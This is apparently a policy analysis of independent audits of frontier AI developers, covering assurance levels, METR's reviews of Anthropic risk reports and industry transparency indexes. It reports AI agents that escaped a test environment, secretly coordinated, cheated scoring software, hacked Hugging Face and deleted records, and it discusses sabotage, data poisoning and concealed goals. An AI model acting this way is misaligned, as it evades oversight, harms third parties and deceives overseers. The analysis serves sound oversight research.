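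The result may reflect what the auditors were certifying. In a 2013 draft of their study, Vidovic and colleagues point out that the certificate showed that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and checking its progress, but did not require any particular level of emissions. Certification also had less left to change by 2002, when government rules covered 75% of Responsible Care's requirements, up from 13% in 1988.

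Evidence on similar certificates elsewhere is more favourable. The chemical industry modelled its scheme on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The 2013 draft describes two careful studies in which plants certified under that standard cut their pollution more than uncertified ones. However, most of the certified plants had chosen certification, and a plant that already plans to cut pollution has a good reason to seek a certificate.

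The obvious counterpart for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which also certifies management systems. Management-system certificates made no measurable difference to pollution or accidents in the chemical industry.

### A compulsory regime that relied on the company

Mandatory review does not guarantee an independent check either. The Federal Aviation Administration must approve any airliner that carries passengers in the United States, but it has long delegated much of the detailed work to manufacturers' employees. When it approved the Boeing 737 MAX, it relied on Boeing staff to assess many of the aircraft's systems, including new flight-control software that could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Boeing expanded the software's power during development, and two Boeing pilots misled agency officials about the change, so the manuals for airline pilots did not mention the software.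 Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In 2020 Congress tightened the agency's oversight of the employees who act on its behalf.

This was government certification with delegated inspectors rather than a third-party audit, and most aircraft approved in the same way have been very safe. The failure is still relevant because Amodei's 2026 essay uses aviation as its model for testing frontier AI. The regulator had full legal power to refuse approval, but it lacked information that only the company had and depended on people whose employer wanted the aircraft in service.

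### How far the comparison with AI holds

Most of this evidence comes from financial audits because they are common and well documented. Frontier AI differs from finance in ways that strengthen some of the lessons and weaken others.

Financial audits and audits of foundation models differ in who rewards a company for having one. A bank that lends on false accounts loses its own money, so it charges more to a company that has dropped its audit. The victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may not be a customer of the developer, and so can't charge it more for skipping an audit. Customers may pay for assurance that a model is reliable and keeps their data secret, because those things affect them, but they have less reason to pay for assurance that it won't help a stranger build a weapon. Voluntary audits are therefore likely to be more thorough on reliability and data security than on misuse, where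 the public needs them more.

The same difference makes the main drawback of a mandate look smaller. In Britain, compulsory audits made it harder for sound but little-known companies to stand out, and some of them invested less as a result. Kausar and colleagues found that this mattered less for companies that could reassure investors in other ways. The leading AI developers are famous and already raise enormous sums, so a compulsory audit is unlikely to stop a good one from raising money. Smaller developers might have more to lose, which is a reason to exempt them.

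The European lesson applies differently to AI because there are so few developers. In Germany, thousands of reluctant companies created a market for cheap auditors, and a dozen AI developers could not support many such firms. But a reluctant developer needs only one lenient auditor and could afford to pay it well, so a low fee might not be the warning sign in AI that it was in Europe and Gujarat.

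The greatest difference between financial auditing at that time and AI auditing now is in their criteria. By the time American law required audits, the profession's leading textbook was in its fourth edition and most listed companies had been audited several times. Brundage and colleagues write that standards for how AI companies should work with outside assessors are only beginning to form. The American evidence therefore cannot show what happens when a legislature imposes audits on a field this young. The closest warning is McKesson & Robbins, where the law had adopted the profession's customs along with a serious omission that nobody had yet noticed. AI auditors have had much less time to find omissions in their own methods, so a statute that fixes today's methods in detail would be riskier than one that requires access and lets the methods change.

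The chemical studies also had data that AI lacks. King and Lenox could judge Responsible Care only because American law made plants report their toxic emissions whether or not they had joined, and they warn that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. Without those figures, the main evidence would have been the programme's own favourable progress reports. A legislature that wants to learn from a trial of voluntary AI audits needs a similar measure, such as compulsory reporting of serious incidents by every frontier developer, including those that refuse an audit. It would have to start collecting the reports before the trial began to have a baseline.

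## Case reports from voluntary audits of foundation models

Outsiders have assessed many frontier models with the developers' consent, and some have published enough detail to show how they worked. Their reports are hard to compare because one team may have spent weeks reading confidential documents while another ran hacking tests. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and colleagues offer a common scale.

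### Four levels of assurance

Suppose a developer states that it tested a new model for hacking skills before release and found no serious danger.

At AAL-1, an auditor has between a few weeks and a few months to check the company's account of how well its model can hack. The auditor sends requests to several versions of the model with the safety filters on and off, runs some hacking tests and reads a limited set of internal documents. If the model is clearly better at hacking than the company admitted, the auditor should notice. But the auditor mostly relies on the company's statements about everything else, such as how it trained the model and whether it has a riskier one in-house.

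An AAL-2 audit relies more on direct evidence. The auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests, reads the records of the release decision, interviews staff in several departments and confirms that the audited model is the one customers use. These checks could expose a company that published only its most flattering results. They could still miss a fault in an area the auditor did not sample, or a determined effort to deceive.

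At AAL-3, auditors have the model's weights and can examine anything in the company. They also track its computing power, so the company would struggle to train a large model without their knowledge. Someone other than the company must pay them.

AAL-4 audits should hold up even if a well-resourced company tries to cheat. Several independently chosen teams would make unannounced inspections and use hardware that keeps tamper-evident records. Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might need audits like these to verify an agreement on AI safety.

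| Level | Duration | What the auditors still assume | Estimated cost | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000–600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
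| AAL-3 | Several years | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Nobody has a completely new way to evade detection | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues called the cost estimates very uncertain, and they assumed large investments soon when they set dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

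At the end of 2025, most outside evaluations of foundation models fell short of AAL-1, the minimum level for an audit. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers, examined a model once, and paid little attention to how the company managed risk. Brundage and colleagues counted only a few engagements as AAL-1 audits and conceded that some professions would not call work at this level an audit.

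### Three engagements side by side

The fullest accounts of recent engagements come from METR, a non-profit evaluator. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful actions the model takes by itself. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assesses Anthropic's separate argument that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a group of OpenAI's AI agents that hacked another company in July 2026.

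| | Anthropic: sabotage | Anthropic: automated research | OpenAI: agent incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | METR | METR | METR, with a researcher from Redwood Research |
| Time | 11 February to 4 March 2026 | 6 March to 27 April 2026 | Six days on site between 29 July and 16 August 2026 |
| Non-public material | The unredacted report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions | An internal review, monitoring results and the questions from a staff survey | About 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, their messages, and conversations with nine researchers |
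| Developer's control over publication | Could redact or veto | Could redact or veto | Could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms |
| Main finding | Risk very low but not negligible, though parts of the argument were weak | Risk very low, but the report's evidence did not establish it | Hundreds of agents cooperated to cheat on a test and attack a company |
| Developer's response | Revised its report | Expected to correct its account of the survey | Invited the team back twice and supplied fuller records |

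METR took no fee from OpenAI, in line with its standard policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the records. METR valued this use at roughly $400,000, about what Brundage and colleagues had expected an entire AAL-1 audit to cost.

The two Anthropic reviews resemble AAL-1 audits, since METR relied heavily on what the company told it. The OpenAI investigation is harder to classify because the team saw raw records that an AAL-1 auditor would not normally get, but those records concerned one incident, and the team did not assess how the company managed risk. The AALs combine depth and breadth in one number, so a statute that required an AAL-2 audit would still need to specify which parts of the company the auditor must cover.

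### Agreeing with Anthropic's conclusion but not its evidence

METR had tried out this kind of review in October 2025 with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Brundage and colleagues count that engagement, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, among the first AAL-1 audits.

Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 covered eight ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as a model planting hidden flaws in software or poisoning the data used to train its successors. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but had two main objections. The first was that Anthropic relied on artificial test scenarios without analysing in depth how often the model recognized them or what it did as a result, a problem researchers have also met in experiments on test awareness. The second was that Anthropic had little evidence on the limits of what the model could do by itself. METR knew of some minor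 misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, so it suspected there was more. METR was "uncertain" whether to accept Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals.

METR would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In its original review of the automated-research argument, METR (2026) wrote that if it had to rely on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably disagree that the risk was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use. An auditor who has to reach a verdict before release would not have evidence from public use. If a law made release depend on such an audit, the auditor might often have to conclude that the developer had not proved its case.

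METR's review led Anthropic to revise its sabotage report, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. The withdrawn objections concerned the report's reasoning, such as its failure to state clearly which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage. The review improved Anthropic's argument, but this is not evidence that it changed how Anthropic trains or supervises its models. METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all in-house use of its programming agent, Claude Code, instead of about 10%.

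### What the second look at a survey revealed

Both reviews discussed the same survey of 16 Anthropic employees, but METR's account of it changed between them. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven chose the lowest answer, "unlikely", and five gave answers that implied a higher chance. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

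In its sabotage review, METR wrote that all five survey respondents had changed their answers. It accepted this count, though it worried that the follow-up might have pressured them. For the automated-research review, METR received the survey questions and more details of the follow-up, and learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It then judged that the published result was inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

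The questions also used "unlikely" for any probability below 50%. If all 16 people had thought the model had a 40% chance of being able to do the job, they would all have chosen "unlikely". Nobody would have expected the model to meet the threshold, but "very low risk" would have been a poor summary of their views.

One missing answer out of 16 did not change METR's conclusion. But METR examined the same survey twice and found an error only when it saw more of the underlying material. Even then, it saw summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees rather than the messages themselves. AAL-2 differs from AAL-1 in that the auditor checks the company's evidence instead of the company's description of it.

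### Publishing criticism while the developer holds a veto

Anthropic could have blocked either of METR's reviews but did not, and its redactions were slight. METR reworded one minor criticism of the sabotage report to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and Anthropic redacted nothing from the other review. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

The agreements also made the veto less dangerous by leaving METR free to disclose, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. If Anthropic had used its veto, outsiders could have asked what had happened to the review. A public announcement at the start of every audit would make ratings shopping harder with almost no added burden, and legislators could require one even where audits remain voluntary.

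METR also reviewed all five passages redacted from Anthropic's sabotage report, which let readers who couldn't see them learn from an outsider whether they mattered. It concluded that publishing the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and added little to public understanding of the risk. METR thought that Anthropic could safely have released some of the information in one passage and had given an incomplete reason for redacting another.

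### Governments and private laboratories test the models

Most outside assessments test a model rather than review a company's safety argument. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the British institute tested more than 30 frontier systems in two years. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. CAISI's May 2026 agreements extended American government testing to three more developers.

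A laboratory that tests several companies' models can notice trends that no single developer would see. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. Together with AISI's earlier results for Claude Mythos Preview, this suggested that recent gains in hacking ability were not confined to one company's models. In September 2026, AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to make unauthorized attacks on software that others rely on.

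Private firms run similar tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any at the highest level. The public can use such figures to check the developer's own test results, but not its safeguards or release decisions.

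The figures also depend on how the tester sets up the task. Scientific American quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on AISI's findings about misbehaving agents: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Developers had built those agents to find flaws in software, and testers put them in environments that were badly designed or deliberately permissive. A report that gives the rate of bad behaviour without the agent's instructions and permissions would be easy to misread.

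Some outside work goes beyond measuring what a model can do:

- AISI has tested safeguards. OpenAI reported that the institute began trying to break its protections against biological misuse in May 2025, and that the work would continue instead of ending with a particular launch. This partly answers the complaint that outside assessments go out of date.
- Assessors have reviewed a developer's methods. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it retrained them to estimate the worst that a malicious user could make them do. Repeating this would have been expensive, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticize its methods and results instead. Such a review costs less than a fresh test, but the reviewers depend on the developer's data.
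- Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, has given advice about a release. In 2025 it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic against deploying it, because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic published this advice and released a later version of the model. OpenAI has also used tests from Apollo in deciding whether its models are ready.

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, by contrast, paired organizations that were using generative AI with specialist testing firms to learn how to test applications in their working environment. A firm that tests a hospital's chatbot may learn a lot about checking medical answers, but it will not see how the underlying model's developer decides when to release its models.

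The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), launched in January 2026, focuses on audits of frontier developers. In *The Launch of AVERI*, co-founder Brundage describes it as a think tank trying to make such audits effective and universal. It does not appear to have published a completed audit of a developer, so its contribution so far is a proposal for how audits should work.

Testing can itself cause harm, as AISI's July incident with Claude Mythos 5 showed. After incidents in outside tests of its models, OpenAI promised to review its approach, including when testers may connect a model to the internet or lower its safeguards, and when a test must stop. AISI described its security changes in October and acknowledged that it had more work to do. A law requiring many more of these tests would also need standards for containing them, which small new auditing firms might struggle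 to meet.

### How OpenAI's agents hacked another company

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week after the first bad behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

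OpenAI invited METR to investigate. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had discovered a way to leave messages for one another. Some had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they looked for a way to fool the scoring software. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Some also tried to disguise or delete records of their actions.

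This was deeper access to an incident than the public could have had, and METR praised OpenAI for it. But the two sides had agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked to add. They concerned which models were involved, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why. METR did not examine these subjects:

- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern
- how the behaviour arose in training
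- whether OpenAI's safeguards had been effective
- how well OpenAI had investigated, and whether its planned repairs would work.

According to The Decoder, METR had said just before the agreement that a full investigation would require investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators had access to the records and interviewed staff, but they could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had also made inaccessible to its own researchers. The training was outside the investigation's scope.

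Within two weeks of METR's report, other people described extensive agent activity that had been outside its remit. In a letter to OpenAI, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had also left messages on text-sharing sites and on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Researchers found this activity from traces on public websites, without help from OpenAI.

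METR did not consider this evidence because its agreement excluded the question of a wider pattern. Blumenthal blamed OpenAI, citing a press report that the company had dictated the terms and supplied data for only one week. The report was roughly right about the data. OpenAI set a window of 18 days, and nearly all the records METR read came from the last seven. However, OpenAI was generous within the narrow scope it had agreed to. It gave METR more records when asked and allowed it to publish the limits of its remit. Blumenthal concluded that independent audits should be mandatory, as his own bill would require.

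### The practices that outsiders have not examined

METR had warned of this type of failure in May, about two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Its *Frontier Risk Report* assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using in-house. All four companies took part voluntarily and supplied their most capable internal models and confidential information. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, some of which involved escaping from test environments or hiding what they had done.

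The assessment may have been useful despite the attack, since OpenAI might have had a worse incident without it. But the assessors could not require anyone to fix what they found. A regulator might have been able to, if the law let it require fixes as well as order audits.

No outsider appears to have published an examination of the company practices behind the July incident, before or since. Such an examination would cover why the agents could communicate, why OpenAI took so long to connect them with the attack, and whether its repairs have worked. The public has OpenAI's own account of these points.

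An AAL-2 audit in June might have helped, because it would have included interviews with safety and security staff and records of earlier incidents. Several OpenAI researchers told METR after the attack that the models had been improvising unauthorized message boards since at least May. If staff knew this in June, an auditor who asked about recent incidents could have heard about it before the attack. If they found out only afterwards, the auditor would probably have needed to search the records independently, which is closer to AAL-3.

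The investigation also shows why a narrow audit can reassure people too much. METR stated the investigation's limits prominently, so a careful reader would know that nobody had assessed the safeguards, but a headline that "independent experts investigated the incident" would give a different impression. Legislators could reduce this risk by requiring every public audit summary to list the important subjects the auditor did not examine.

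### Checking that the records are complete

OpenAI chose which records the auditors saw, as developers would in many audits. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 records, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. That search would tend to miss agents that had used the message board but not joined the attack. When METR pointed this out, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 records from a simpler search for any agent that had used the board.

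METR then tested the new set by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the record of the agent that had written each one. If the set had lacked a tenth of the activity, about ten of the messages should have had no match. METR concluded that the agents in its set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

An auditor can use this method elsewhere, for instance by picking model releases at random and asking for the safety test that should have preceded each one. The method works only when the auditor has a separate list to compare with the records. METR had the message board, so it could be confident about messages there, but not about what agents had posted on websites in Germany.

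OpenAI originally offered METR two days, but return visits let METR correct mistakes that would otherwise have gone into its report. METR substantially revised its findings after each visit.

Even so, six days was far too short to read the records, many of which ran to millions of tokens. METR had AI agents do most of the reading and spot-checked their work. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made errors, including one that left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that the model had slanted its reports. An auditor could reduce this risk by having another company's model repeat part of the analysis, if the developer lets confidential records leave its systems.

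The reporting terms are also worth copying. METR marked most redactions in the text and stated at the top of its report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an acceptable explanation. METR's staff have also contributed to AEF-1, a standard for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations, according to its progress report (METR, 2025). If such terms became routine, regulators could adopt them rather than write their own, and developers would have to explain any refusal.

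### Developers decide when to let auditors in

The developers in all these cases invited their auditors, so the selection effect applies and none of the cases shows how an unwilling developer would behave. Checking records against an independent list would matter even more at such a company. The work may not be as fast or friendly as it was at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Relying on invitations can also influence how auditors write their reports. METR wrote that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting, though it stands by its conclusions. METR had taken no fee, so this pressure came from its need for access. Refusing payment therefore achieves only part of what the Gujarat reforms did, because those reforms also stopped factories from choosing their auditors.

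Developers can also stop inviting outside reviewers. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered newer models than the ones METR had reviewed. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees it, could have requested an outside review of the report. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the Trust had not, and advised it to do so next time. There may have been a good reason, and one omission does not establish a trend. But the company has been among the developers most willing to accept outside scrutiny, and a law requiring annual audits would have made an outside review mandatory even for Anthropic.

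By the time METR arrived, Hugging Face had gone to the FBI and OpenAI had publicly admitted responsibility, so the company had little left to hide about the basic facts and much to gain from an independent account. Blumenthal's letter, citing a magazine report, quotes an OpenAI employee as writing that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. The Hugging Face case doesn't show whether OpenAI would have invited METR to investigate one of those incidents before anyone outside had heard of it, which would be a harder test of voluntary auditing.

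## Surveys and counts: how common outside assessment is and what experts want

Case reports cover only developers that invited outsiders in. To find out how common outside assessment is across the industry, researchers have counted what companies disclose in their public documents. Other researchers have asked experts what developers should do. Expert support does not show how common audits are, because experts can overwhelmingly favour audits that few companies commission.

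### Outside testing before release

The most recent count is in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute's staff gathered public documents and sent each company a questionnaire, which five returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies.

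One indicator is whether outsiders tested a company's flagship model before its release. The institute found such tests at four companies:

| Company and model | Outside testers named | Main risks tested | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | The UK's AISI | Hacking, misalignment | Testers may publish after company review; pay not specified |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Five organizations, including AISI, its American counterpart and Apollo Research | Hacking, biology, deception | Offers to pay all testers, though some decline; reviews what they publish about pre-release work |
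| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | Weapons, hacking, loss of control, manipulation | Pays testers; publishes its own summary of their findings |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight organizations, including Apollo Research, Irregular and Deloitte | Hacking, biology, loss of control, harmful requests | Pay and right to publish not specified |

Of the other five, the Chinese company Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no such tests. The institute found no details for xAI and no public mention of outside testing at DeepSeek, Alibaba or the French company Mistral.

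Even at the four companies that reported tests, outsiders had limited time. At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, no tester had continuous access for more than three weeks. OpenAI's outside tests finished after many of its staff had begun using the model, too late to prevent harm from that early use. Meta reported that its tests finished before broad in-house use.

A second indicator, which is closer to an audit, tracks whether a company commissioned independent experts to verify its own tests for dangerous capabilities and to judge how it interpreted the results. The institute entered "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies.

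### Why a count of disclosures is not a count of audits

Despite that result, an outsider has reviewed at least one developer's safety evidence. By the end of April 2026, METR had finished two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, both concerning Claude Opus 4.6. The index covered Opus 4.7, and a yes-or-no entry for one model can easily miss work on the model before it.

Counts can also make outside assessment look more thorough than it is. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers scored each item separately, agreeing 89% of the time, and the companies could then respond. Five companies (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) earned the point for naming the outside parties they contract to evaluate risks. Because the indicator concerns who those parties are, a brief test of a chatbot's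 refusals could earn the same point as months of work inside the company.

Google and Meta did not earn that point, but about seven months later the Future of Life Institute listed outside testers for both. The companies may have become more open or done more testing, but the difference is weak evidence of a trend because the two indexes used different questions and covered different models.

The best-known trend in these data is the fall in the average transparency score from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The two scores are hard to compare because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only nine unchanged, and made some of the questions stricter. The number of companies submitting reports is a clearer sign of declining cooperation. It fell from 14 in 2024 to seven in 2025, even though the researchers contacted more companies in 2025.

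Missing disclosures make it especially hard to check whether companies keep their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments first announced in 2023. They turned the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the commitments' own words, and looked for evidence in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if they found enough evidence and 0 otherwise. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

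A zero could mean that a company broke its promise, or that it kept the promise without publishing anything about it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft. In the 2025 transparency index, which covered a partly different group of companies, eight of 13 disclosed how they protect their weights. Wan and colleagues attribute the better result to new disclosures that their index prompted. At least some of those companies had probably been protecting their weights before they disclosed it.

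A law requiring developers to disclose their audits could raise the number of reported audits without causing any new ones. For example, if ten developers have had an audit but only four have said so, the count would rise from four to ten.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and that companies publish that evidence, for example in a report six months after signing. This advice applies to the White House accord of September 2026. If its six signatories announce only that they have hired auditors, researchers could count the auditors but not judge what they were able to examine.

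### What outsiders can study without an invitation

Outsiders study some risks extensively without a company's cooperation. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued when releasing models with 248 sources published after release, 211 of them entirely from third parties. It used a standard scheme to score the reporting on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

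The developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact was declining. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more widely and rigorously. Researchers can study these subjects by putting questions to a public model. But only the developer can give an authoritative account of where its data came from, what its infrastructure costs or how it treats data workers. In interviews, developers indicated that such disclosures were a low priority unless they helped sell the product or satisfied a legal requirement.

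None of this measures how common audits are. Reuel and colleagues left out the cooperative evaluations by AISI, METR and Apollo Research because those concern other risks, such as biological weapons. But their findings help identify what a mandate could add. Researchers will probably keep testing public models for bias whether or not a law requires it, while a legal right to see internal records would let them study subjects they cannot study now.

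### Which developers are open without a mandate

Companies that sell their models mainly to other businesses seem to disclose more about them. In the 2025 transparency index, the four such companies averaged 68 points, more than double the average of the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Amazon, one of the four, was an exception with only 39 points. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building a product on someone else's model takes on some of its risks, and so wants to know more about it. This fits the economic theory of disclosure, but that theory gives less reason to expect openness about risks to people who aren't customers.

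Public rankings seem to put only modest pressure on companies. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, ranked fourth to eighth. Wan and colleagues think such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

The counts also bear on the selection effect. The Future of Life Institute's experts gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment and Meta a D+. The five companies with no reported outside testing received a D− or an F. But the experts considered outside testing when they graded, so the pattern is partly circular.

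Benchmark scores are a better check because they do not depend on disclosure. The index reports results from Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, which tests how models handle matters such as violence, fraud and harassment. The best possible score is 1. Mistral scored 0.67 and DeepSeek 0.80, well below Anthropic at 0.96 and OpenAI at 0.97. But Alibaba, which like Mistral and DeepSeek had no publicly reported outside testing, had the highest score, 0.98. A lack of reported outside testing is therefore a poor guide to how a company's model behaves on this benchmark. The benchmark does not measure the catastrophic risks that frontier audits are mainly meant to address, so the selection effect could still be strong for those risks.

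Companies can also weaken their voluntary commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the institute's report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. The pledges concerned pausing rather than outside assessment, and Meta expanded its outside testing over the same period. Still, a company that can drop a safety pledge when competitors do not match it could stop consenting to audits for the same reason.

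### What experts and auditors say they want

Opinion surveys have found strong support for audits since before most of these practices existed. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey sent to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, 51 of whom replied. They rated their agreement with 50 statements about what companies trying to build human-level AI should do, and 98% somewhat or strongly agreed that these companies should commission third-party audits of powerful models before deploying them.

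About 50 people agreed, which would still be a majority of those invited even if all 41 who did not reply had disagreed. But the researchers chose whom to invite, and the average response to each of the 50 statements was agreement. Respondents did not have to choose between an audit and some other use of the same money or time. The statement also concerned what companies should do, so a person could agree with it and still oppose a law requiring audits.

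In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organizations involved in auditing algorithms or in closely related work. They received 152 responses to an anonymous survey and interviewed ten leaders in the field. Their first recommendation was to require the owners and operators of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clearly defined standards. Auditors stand to gain work from such a requirement, but they also know better than most people what prevents a good audit. The study predates ChatGPT, and many of the systems its respondents knew made narrower decisions, such as whom to hire. The recommendation also depends on clear standards, which frontier AI still largely lacks.

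In 2023, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked whether AI audits should be mandatory, as part of a consultation on AI accountability that drew more than 1,400 comments. Some respondents wanted the government to require audits, at least for high-risk systems, while others thought this premature because the standards were too immature. Anthropic's 2023 comment on red-teaming fell between the two positions. Because anyone could comment, the number of responses on each side would not show how common each view was among experts or the public. In its 2024 report, the NTIA recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk AI as needed.

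The seven experts who graded companies for the 2026 safety index concluded that the credibility of frontier AI safety could no longer rest on self-governance and required outside verification. They warned that new laws would matter only if governments enforced them rigorously, rather than letting companies treat compliance as a formality. Their view is more recent than the surveys, but the Future of Life Institute selected this small panel mainly to grade companies, not to compare audit laws. One member, David Krueger, co-wrote the 2025 paper that argued against waiting for more evidence before regulating, and another, Sneha Revanur, leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

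Broad support for audits can hide disagreement about when to require them. Suppose that 98 of 100 experts favour audits, but 40 of them want a mandate now, 30 want one in two years and 28 want one only once auditors have agreed on standards. No start date then has majority support, and a two-year delay might seem too late to the 40 and too early to the 28.

Survey respondents may also have different kinds of audit in mind. An expert who favours "third-party audits" may be thinking of an auditor who has access to the model's weights and publishes a report, while a company's employee may be thinking of a two-week test under a confidentiality agreement. To guide a legislature, a survey would have to describe a particular law, including its start date, the auditor's access, who chooses and pays the auditor, and what happens after a bad report. It could then vary one feature at a time among randomly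 chosen respondents to find out which features affect their support. The results would still show only which law experts prefer, and experts could be wrong about which one would work.

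## What compulsory audits of digital services have produced

Some audit laws are already in force, so there is evidence beyond surveys of what experts expect. Three mandates for digital services began before auditors had agreed how to do the work. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, orders companies that have mishandled personal data to have outsiders assess their privacy programmes. The results of these mandates can help show whether acting early entrenches poor methods, as opponents argue, or creates the missing auditors and standards, as supporters argue.

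### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool. Fines reach $1,500 per violation, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

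The audit consists mostly of calculating an "impact ratio" for each sex and racial group, which is the share of that group the tool selects divided by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a convention called the four-fifths rule. The city adopted the calculation without the threshold, so under this law an employer may keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.3 as long as it publishes the figure. Publication was meant to lead applicants to avoid biased tools and employers to buy fairer ones.

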